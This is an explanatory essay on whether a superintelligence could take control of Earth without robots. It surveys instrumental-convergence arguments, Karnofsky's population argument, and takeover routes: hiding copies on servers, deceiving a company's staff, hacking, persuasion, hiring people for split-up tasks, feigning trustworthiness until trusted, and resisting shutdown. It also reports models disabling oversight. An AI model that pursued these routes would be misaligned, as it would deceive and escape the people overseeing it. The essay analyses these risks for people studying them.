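# Would a superintelligence need robot armies to take control of Earth, and would it kill humanity if it did?

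## What does it mean for a superintelligence to control the planet?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth, against human wishes. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the possibility for decades, but most people know it from films, in which machines build a robot army that goes to war with human armies and kills everyone or nearly everyone.

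That picture combines three claims: an AI would need its own physical force to win, winning would require mass killing, and an AI that won would exterminate people. Any of them could be true while the others are false. An AI might gain power through persuasion, without any robots, and then kill everyone. It might build a huge robot army and never use it, because every government surrendered. Or it might win a terrible war and leave the survivors alone.

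Researchers disagree about each claim separately. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an extract from *The Precipice* (2020) published in Nautilus, calls the idea that takeover requires robots "a major misconception" and blames Hollywood and the media for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) offer a more careful version of the idea in *Against racing to AGI*. They point out that robotics has progressed slowly, so AI may not soon speed up weapons manufacturing enough to give anyone a decisive lead. This doubt applies mainly to ways of gaining power that depend on new weapons.

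The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. Millions could die in such a war before the AI took control, even if no robots fought. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question whether a project with advanced AI could win without violence, for instance through propaganda and persuasion alone.

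Some people think a superintelligence would kill humanity after taking control. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that an AI indifferent to people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and that "we tend to die as a side effect." His argument applies however the AI came to power.

### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creative scientific work among those fields. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition leaves open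 what hardware a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard it as a common mistake to think that only a conscious AI could be dangerous, since training can produce strategic behaviour in an AI whether or not it is conscious.

A superintelligence that surpasses people in "practically every field" could still be worse than them in some. A universal superintelligence surpasses people in all domains, including strategy, persuasion, engineering and science. This difference matters because each route to power requires particular skills. An AI that excelled at chemistry but was clumsy with people could not win an election through a human candidate, and one that excelled at persuasion but didn't understand engineering would still need human engineers. A universal superintelligence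 could take whichever route was easiest, though it would still need electricity, computers and time, and could not do what is physically impossible.

The other terms are easier to take in side by side.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned | Having goals that conflict with what the developers and users intended | An AI built to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours, because that speeds up the drug trials. |
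| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead in power large enough to allow complete world domination | One state alone learns how to disable every rival's weapons and keep them disabled. |
| Takeover | AI systems coming to hold effectively all power over what happens on Earth, against human wishes | AI systems run the armies, banks and power grids, and no government can countermand them. |
| Disempowerment | People permanently losing the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not they survive | People live long, comfortable lives under an AI that no vote, strike or revolt can overrule. |
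| Extinction | The death of every human being | A disaster kills all eight billion people; one that left ten thousand alive would not count. |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential | A worldwide tyranny forms and lasts for as long as there are people. |

Misalignment comes in degrees. The cancer example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is an extreme case. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a mild one, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. That system is also misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. So we can infer very little about whether an AI would attempt a takeover from the fact that it is misaligned.

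A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to dominate the world, which its holder may choose not to use. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this ability depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a dominator may have to withstand every present and future attack. An AI could therefore, in principle, cause human extinction without ever being able to rule, and be destroyed itself in the process. A takeover also need not cause extinction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) counts a takeover as a catastrophe if people die out or merely lose control of their future, though it is disputed whether loss of control alone is a catastrophe.

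### What control consists of

A superintelligence would control the planet if it could get its way on what matters and stop anyone from reversing that. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure countries that fear its lead in AI, similarly describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes and to sustain that position indefinitely.

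To control the planet, a superintelligence would have to be able both to govern from day to day and to prevent people from switching it off. An AI that could black out a continent would be a terrible threat, but it could not use blackouts to run a tax system. If a president always followed an AI's advice, the AI would get its way every day, but only until somebody switched it off.

A superintelligence could control the planet without managing everything on it. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and be virtually undetectable in daily life. People under it could still vote, trade and argue over school budgets. A singleton is also not bad by definition, since a democratic world republic would be one.

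A ruler can also have control without being able to overpower anyone in person. Ord's examples are Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who each persuaded millions of people to fight for him. An AI that could entice or coerce people in the same way, Ord concludes, "wouldn't need robots at all." These examples fit the part of the definition about getting one's way better than the part about lasting. All three men got their way over enormous territories, but none controlled the planet, and Hitler's enemies destroyed his regime after twelve years. An AI might last longer because it need not die of old age and could hide backup copies of itself on computers around the world. Bostrom also thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. The AI would still need people to act for it physically, at least at first, and whether it could get their help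 depends on how well it could use routes to power such as persuasion, money and hacking.

### Why an AI might seek control at all

Most people want money for the sake of other things, so their reason to get it is instrumental, meaning that it comes from a further goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this idea to a chess robot in the *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). Omohundro said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. As Omohundro put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on. It would have this reason even if it did not fear death.

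Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis. He started from the premise that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so one cannot infer what a superintelligence ultimately wants from its intelligence. Some of its intermediate aims are still predictable, because certain things help with almost any goal: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would calculate fewer if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it. Bostrom concludes that in many situations such an AI would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself.

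Giving an agent a modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep recounting them and building better instruments to check the number, as long as it can become more certain without giving up anything it cares about.

Bostrom qualified this thesis. An agent without easy ways to expand may find expansion not worth the effort, and rival superintelligences complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. The thesis is also about an agent's reasons for acting, not its urges, which is why Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive". For example, filing a tax return helps people with most of their other aims, but nobody has a drive to do it.

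The main philosophical doubt about a takeover is that an agent may have a good use for power and still not pursue it, especially not to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone predicting a takeover therefore has to show that the AI would care so little about such things that it would be willing to disempower everyone to achieve its goals.

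Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in 2021. In their model, which Thorstad examines at length, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. An agent that is switched off can only stay off, while a room containing several connected states offers more possible futures. If the agent gets a reward of 3 for being off and at most 2 anywhere else, it will switch itself off. If the 3 is swapped with the reward of a state in the room, the agent will go into the room instead. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the room as favour shutdown.

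Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He also proposes a test case called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, each of them a way of counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem favours Dreamland over the rooms, and by the same reasoning most agents should retire there for good. A defender can answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do, and the prediction about shutdown loses its support too. This seems to seriously weaken the counting argument, though it doesn't affect Omohundro's simpler point about the chess robot.

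Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the thesis on other grounds. They argue that disempowering humanity would have large benefits and few drawbacks for a sufficiently superior AI. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. An open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no point at which more power stops helping, unlike "have fun tonight", which takes only a little power. This answers the objection that takeover would not be worth the trouble, but it does not quite answer Thorstad. His reluctant bank robber has already been promised an escape and holds back out of concern for others, so the disagreement depends mainly on how much concern for people an AI's goals would include.

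*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points to a different gap. A system might pursue a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. It could be very good at making Walmart profitable, planning and forecasting as a businessperson would, without treating the rest of the universe as raw material for Walmart's profits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any truly general AI could plan, and that a planner can notice when power would be useful. But noticing this doesn't mean the AI would act on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes more modestly that if agents with most possible goals tend to pursue something by default, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that their own agent won't.

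Even in its strongest form, the thesis implies only that a superintelligence would have a motive to take control and remove threats. It does not establish whether people would still be a threat once they had lost.

### What kind of evidence there is

No superintelligence exists as of December 2026, so the evidence about what one would do consists of arguments like these, historical analogies, formal models, and experiments on weaker systems. The experimental results are mixed. Rendall and colleagues cite AIs that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and systems that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list cases in which models tried to disable oversight. Taken at face value, these cases fit the thesis, but they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual computation. Thorstad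 asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power and nobody able to stop it.

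## How could a machine without a body gain power?

A program in a data centre can get people or machines elsewhere to do physical work for it by sending messages, making payments or giving commands. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a powerful AI with no body apart from the computers it runs on. It would still be able to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions over the internet, and would do all this better than the most capable humans.

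In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an AI without a body to crime bosses who run their empires from prison. A jailed boss has power only while people outside expect to gain from obeying him or fear the consequences of refusing. An AI would likewise have to give people a reason to act for it, trick them, or take over machines that already obey commands.

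### Bostrom's six abilities

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom picked out six abilities that might matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. Katja Grace's reading guide to that chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), gives the use of each:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself smarter.
- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support, steering people's decisions and getting out from under human control.
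- Hacking: stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom called these "superpowers." An AI has the hacking superpower, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilization put together. It need not start with all six, since an AI that was good enough at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI improves itself, then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and only later acts in the open.

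The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans enormous power over the physical world. In a review that Grace quotes, Davis replied that much larger improvements earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them, and he suggested that a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to people.

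One commenter on Grace's guide instead attributed human power to people becoming very good at storing knowledge and passing it on. That would explain why elephants did not gain similar power, but it offers little reassurance about AI, which can read most of what people have written and copy whatever it learns to other machines. An AI would at first lack the physical parts of civilization, such as factories, ports and police forces, so it would have to get people to use them on its behalf.

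### A population instead of a genius

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman abilities. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, he assumed that AIs would be only about as capable as people, able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He then estimated how many such AIs there could be.

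The estimate assumes that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky drew on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

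Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though nobody on the other planet could touch anything on Earth. If so, they should find a large population of AIs alarming too. The comparison depends on a large assumption, which Karnofsky states openly, that the AIs all cooperate against humanity. An equally large population whose members wanted different things would be much less of a threat.

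The size of the AI population now looks less certain than it did in 2022. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the hardware it had. OpenAI's models produced around 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so that output would match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to complete a human day's worth of software tasks, which would make only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

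Those 7 million could do only the tasks AI could already do, so they were not equivalent to 7 million people. They would still outnumber the staff of the world's largest employer by more than three to one, but would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. A later Epoch AI analysis puts OpenAI's hardware at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, up from 1.1 million in the earlier estimate.

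The assumption that has become least accurate is that a trained system needs little computing power to run. Newer models do much of their reasoning while answering, which uses a lot of computing power each time. Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this reduces the number of copies a company can run at once. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky supposed, his estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 3 million.

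Each copy of a superintelligence may think much faster than a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, though they would still have to wait as long as anyone else for a bank clerk to reply or a building to be finished. Amodei similarly compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses and, according to Fortune (2026), thinks it "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

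Karnofsky originally claimed that AIs could rival humanity in numbers. With a few million AIs, the argument has to rely more on them being faster or smarter than people, which brings it closer to Bostrom's.

### Could people switch it off?

The copies would run on servers, which people can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. Most of the machines would be in a few places, which humans could attack or shut down if everyone realised what was happening.

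Karnofsky replies that AIs would avoid detection until they had a safe place to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property in their own names. They might falsify what a company's staff see, so that the AIs appear to be working for the company while they use its servers for their own plans. Or they might make a deal with a government for protection. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid individual attacks that would fail and wait for a chance to act together.

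This reply weakens the argument from numbers. Running hundreds of millions of copies takes the computers of a very large AI company, which are the easiest to find and switch off. An AI hiding on rented or stolen servers would have far fewer copies. To run that many in secret, it would have to deceive the company that owned the big data centres, so its chances would depend heavily on how well the staff can check what their machines are doing.

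Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. He thinks a single escaped copy could still be dangerous, because it could rent servers, earn money and multiply, and from outside this might look like a few people running a trading firm. But such an AI would start small and need time to grow, and each new server or human helper would give someone another chance to notice it. Even an AI that was safe from shutdown would need someone to repair its machines.

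### Would other AIs defend people?

Many companies and governments will have AIs, but in 2022 Karnofsky thought these AIs wouldn't keep each other in check if, as a group, they had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, put more weight on the difficulty of coordination than he had three years earlier. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in coordination between AIs at different companies. He still thought humanity would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he said that if several companies had trustworthy AIs, these could detect and counter the rogue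 ones, and that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins.

A misaligned AI's chance of gaining power depends a lot on whether other AIs are misaligned too. If the others were reliable, it would face many equally skilled opponents with far more computing power between them. But if every company used similar training methods with the same flaw, the AIs people relied on for defense might also be misaligned.

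### Earning and spending money

An AI that can do remote work can earn money and pay people to do the things it can't. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argued that anyone can already earn a living from remote jobs and use the money to hire workers in cities they will never visit.

An AI could be very cheap labour. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. Agents were still poor at whole projects in autumn 2025. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports a test on real freelance work worth over $140,000, in which AI agents failed at 97% of the tasks. That result is more than a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

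The profits normally go to whoever owns the AI, so an AI with plans of its own would have to divert some of the money or find a human partner. It would also have trouble owning anything openly. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires people. Karnofsky answers that allies could hold the property, or that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency if the other party was willing.

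A very large fortune would be less useful to an AI than it sounds. When another commenter on Grace's guide worried about an AI trading its way to a large share of the world's wealth, someone replied that governments would close the stock markets before they put up with it. That seems roughly right, because money in an account is worth something only while banks and courts honour it. An AI would do better to spend modest sums without attracting attention than to try to amass a huge fortune.

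### Hiring people

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical tasks. *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an article in The Decoder, explains that people list their skills and location, and agents find them through a software interface, assign the work, and pay them in cryptocurrency once it is done. One early listing offered $100 to hold up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and another asked someone to collect a package from a post office. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick.

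Many people signed up, but they found very little work. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public listing on 20 February. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers but had only 303 listings. Some listings wanted hundreds of people for the same task, so together they offered 12,049 places, of which workers had filled 295. Most of the tasks marked "completed" had no recorded worker. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, writing in the Daily Friend, gives a much higher figure of 5,500 tasks completed in February, but that is still only about one for every hundred registered workers.

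Business was slow by other accounts too. The founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user a month. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. Futurism reported that within a week, people looking for work had overrun the board where agents were supposed to post tasks.

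It is also unclear how many employers were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, but a person could have been behind any of them. Little had changed by the end of May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings. Requesters had cancelled more than half, and only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the employer. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

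This is mixed evidence about whether an AI could take over. The site had plenty of people willing to work for AIs, though too few AIs to employ them. But signing up is free, and it doesn't show that someone would do dangerous or illegal work for a machine. Nor has anyone shown that an AI could manage thousands of strangers on a complicated project.

Some of the listings were already worrying. Mehta and Deshkumar screened them with seven simple rules, which flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm. These included requests to create accounts under false pretences, pose as someone else and gather information about particular places. The typical price was $25 per worker. People who took these jobs could see their own task but not its purpose, and the site labelled almost every employer as human, including those that posted through software. An AI that could split a harmful plan into innocent-looking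 tasks might therefore get help from people who would refuse if they understood the plan.

### Persuasion

An AI could also persuade people to help it, or at least to leave it alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well current systems persuade people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

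People moved an average of 9.4 points along the scale, which doesn't mean that 9% of them changed sides. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

AI persuaded people by packing the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the message to each person's psychology, which many people have feared, added less than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Extra training in persuasion also brought a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, up to the level of the much larger GPT-4o. So neither an AI nor its opponents would need a giant data centre to be persuasive.

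AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Its advantage came from writing more text, faster. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. AI was also better at persuading people to give to charity. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, and talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

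These effects may be too modest and short-lived to give a machine power. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 study, which followed people for five to ten months, AI's effect dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers in paid surveys, and the typical conversation with an AI or a human persuader lasted 14 minutes. Most voters would not spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot. Larger models may not be much more persuasive, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues predicted that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

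Small shifts in voters' preferences can matter in a close election. In a *Nature* experiment described by the think tank AEI, six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. An AI could also talk to the same people repeatedly. But if every campaign used equally persuasive AIs, much of the advantage might cancel out.

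An AI might not need to persuade the public. If it convinced one engineer to give it access to a system, it wouldn't matter if the engineer regretted it a month later. We can learn little about such cases from the experiments, because changing someone's opinion on a policy is quite different from getting them to break rules at work, which could get them fired. An engineer can also ask colleagues for advice, and an organisation can require two people to approve anything dangerous.

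### Attachment

Some people have become loyal to an AI that wasn't trying to recruit them. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less often, many users demanded it back. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this surprised some OpenAI researchers. They argue that a smart AI that set out to build a following could do much better.

A company that wants to shut down a dangerous system may have to do it against its customers' wishes, and the more those customers depend on the system, the more a shutdown will cost the company. But the GPT-4o users were asking OpenAI to change its mind, and OpenAI could still shut the model down. Their campaign is decent evidence that people will speak up for an AI, but much weaker evidence that they would hide one from the police or fight for it.

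### Breaking into computers

An AI that could break into other people's computers could steal money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines, and find secrets to use for blackmail. Karnofsky has the impression that security weaknesses are common and that finding them often takes no exceptional skill. He suggests that AIs might start with the servers of the company that runs them.

Hacking and hiring can support each other. Many websites send a code to a phone or ask for proof of identity to keep automated programs out. In RentAHuman's February 2026 listings, Mehta and Deshkumar found one offering $60 for help with such a login code and eight involving fraudulent accounts or credentials, in one case up to a hundred. They compare the site to services that pay people to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, except that RentAHuman's workers can also act in the physical world.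 They could not show that an AI had thought of any of these schemes by itself.

Breaking into a computer does not give lasting control over whatever it runs. The owners can disconnect it, restore it from a backup or go back to telephones and paper for a while. They also have AIs to help look for intruders. Karnofsky thought AIs might be able to take over human weapons systems if they greatly outnumbered the people working on security and could coordinate with the AIs assisting those people. This route to power therefore again depends on whether the defenders' AIs are trustworthy. By the 2025 80,000 Hours interview, he was discussing both cyberattacks and persuasion as overrated risks, and his main worry was research and development by AI.

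### Authority that people hand over

In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to wait. It could be helpful, honest and harmless for years, and people would put it in charge of more and more. Once it was writing everyone's code and everyone had learned to trust it, it could take control before anyone had a chance to resist.

This strategy avoids most of the difficulties described so far. The AI needs no secret servers or stolen money, and it only has to persuade people that it is useful. The strategy would also be very hard to detect, because an AI waiting for its chance would behave just like a trustworthy one, and even years of good behaviour wouldn't show which it was. Researchers would have to look for signs of deception inside the system, and Karnofsky doubted that these would convince many people if the AI had never done anything wrong.

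Waiting would also be risky for an AI, because its developers might retrain or replace it before it had enough power, or a rival might move first. People might also keep the final say over the most important decisions, although control could pass to AI gradually even if no AI planned to take it.

### Robots, weapons and institutions

An AI might also use machines that already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a smart enough AI could do a lot with the robots already in service. It could take control of them by hacking or deception, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet. Karnofsky thought businesses and armies might give AIs control of large numbers of vehicles, drones and aircraft because it was useful.

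Some automated systems already direct people. Another reader of Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as the software instructs. An AI that controlled the software could send goods anywhere without the workers noticing. Lee agreed this was a good example but had trouble seeing how anyone would get from there to ruling the world.

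Lee has a similar objection to Karnofsky's idea that AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilization. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. The factory's workers would become suspicious, and some of them would tell the government. A factory on a deserted island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks winning a global war would take much heavier equipment.

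Thinking harder would not remove these delays or supply facts that nobody has discovered. A new machine or weapon needs prototypes and tests, which take time however clever the designer is. An AI could direct experiments in other people's laboratories, as Amodei imagines, and test some designs in simulation, which developers already use to speed up robot training. But it would still have to wait for the physical experiments, and a simulation can't include an effect that nobody knows about. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence might not need robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. That would avoid the need for Lee's factories, but the AI would have to get an entirely new technology to work with very few tests.

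Lee's objection is much weaker against an AI that works through a government than against one that builds an army from nothing, because a government already has an army and doesn't need to hide its factories. An AI could gain that kind of influence by advising leaders, blackmailing them or running systems they depend on, and small groups of people have sometimes taken over states from within. It would then rely on thousands of officers and officials who follow orders because they think the orders are legitimate. Many of them might stop obeying if they found out where the orders came from, so the AI would have to keep its role secret, make it lawful or become so useful that they didn't mind.

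Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI out of weapons and key infrastructure, rather than trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One of his readers objected that this would mean giving up a lot of productivity, and Lee admits that people may not have the foresight and discipline to do it.

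## Have small groups taken over large societies before?

Small groups have several times gained control of much larger societies, mostly by getting members of those societies to fight for them or obey them. Kokotajlo collected three examples in a 2020 AI Impacts essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that it is possible to take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

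### The conquistadors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including over 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés obtained an audience with the emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. An uprising drove the Spaniards out in 1520. They returned the next year and took the capital with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule.

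Around 99% of the army that captured Tenochtitlán was therefore local. Kokotajlo gives the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which would make the two sides roughly equal. But according to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that 200 native soldiers fought alongside every Spaniard and that together they outnumbered the Aztecs by four or five to one. He also gives much of the credit to indigenous leaders who had been waiting for a chance to rise against the emperor. If he is right, Cortés joined the larger side and ended up in charge of it.

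Gaining control of Mexico also took the Spanish much longer than the siege did. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after invading. But Restall, writing for Oxford University Press, says that the thousand Spaniards present at the end of the siege were very far from controlling Mexico, and that military campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer soldiers, 168, when he entered Inca territory in 1532 during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. After murdering him, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region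 until 1572.

The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had similar technology and sometimes more cannons. He too relied on local allies, but he wanted to control trade rather than rule whole empires.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of conquest than their opponents had of resisting it. Pizarro could copy Cortés's methods, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations. Kokotajlo is not a historian and calls this a guess.

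One reader, Matthew Barnett, objected that disease mattered far more than technology or cunning. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90 to 95% of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war. Within a few years it had killed 60 to 90% of the Inca population. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans were already immune to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

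Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this objection and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the conquests, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, the only one of the conquerors who won without the help of an epidemic. But Afonso captured ports rather than empires, so his case least resembles a takeover.

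The conquests were also extremely violent. Winter writes in *Conquest* that the priest Bartolomé de las Casas accused both Cortés and Pizarro of massacres. In Noticonquista's *Los tres grandes mitos sobre la Caída de Tenochtitlan*, Restall calls the siege the merciless end of a war full of cruelty. These cases show that a small group can win without a large army of its own, but its recruits may kill many people, and unplanned epidemics may kill even more.

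### The East India Company

The East India Company, a British trading corporation, conquered much of India with an army made up mainly of Indians, though it did not begin with a plan to rule the country. Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020), an extract from William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy*, describes how the bankers and merchants of Bengal turned against their ruler, Siraj ud-Daula, because he threatened their income from trade. They allied with discontented parts of his army and brought in the Company's troops to help depose him.

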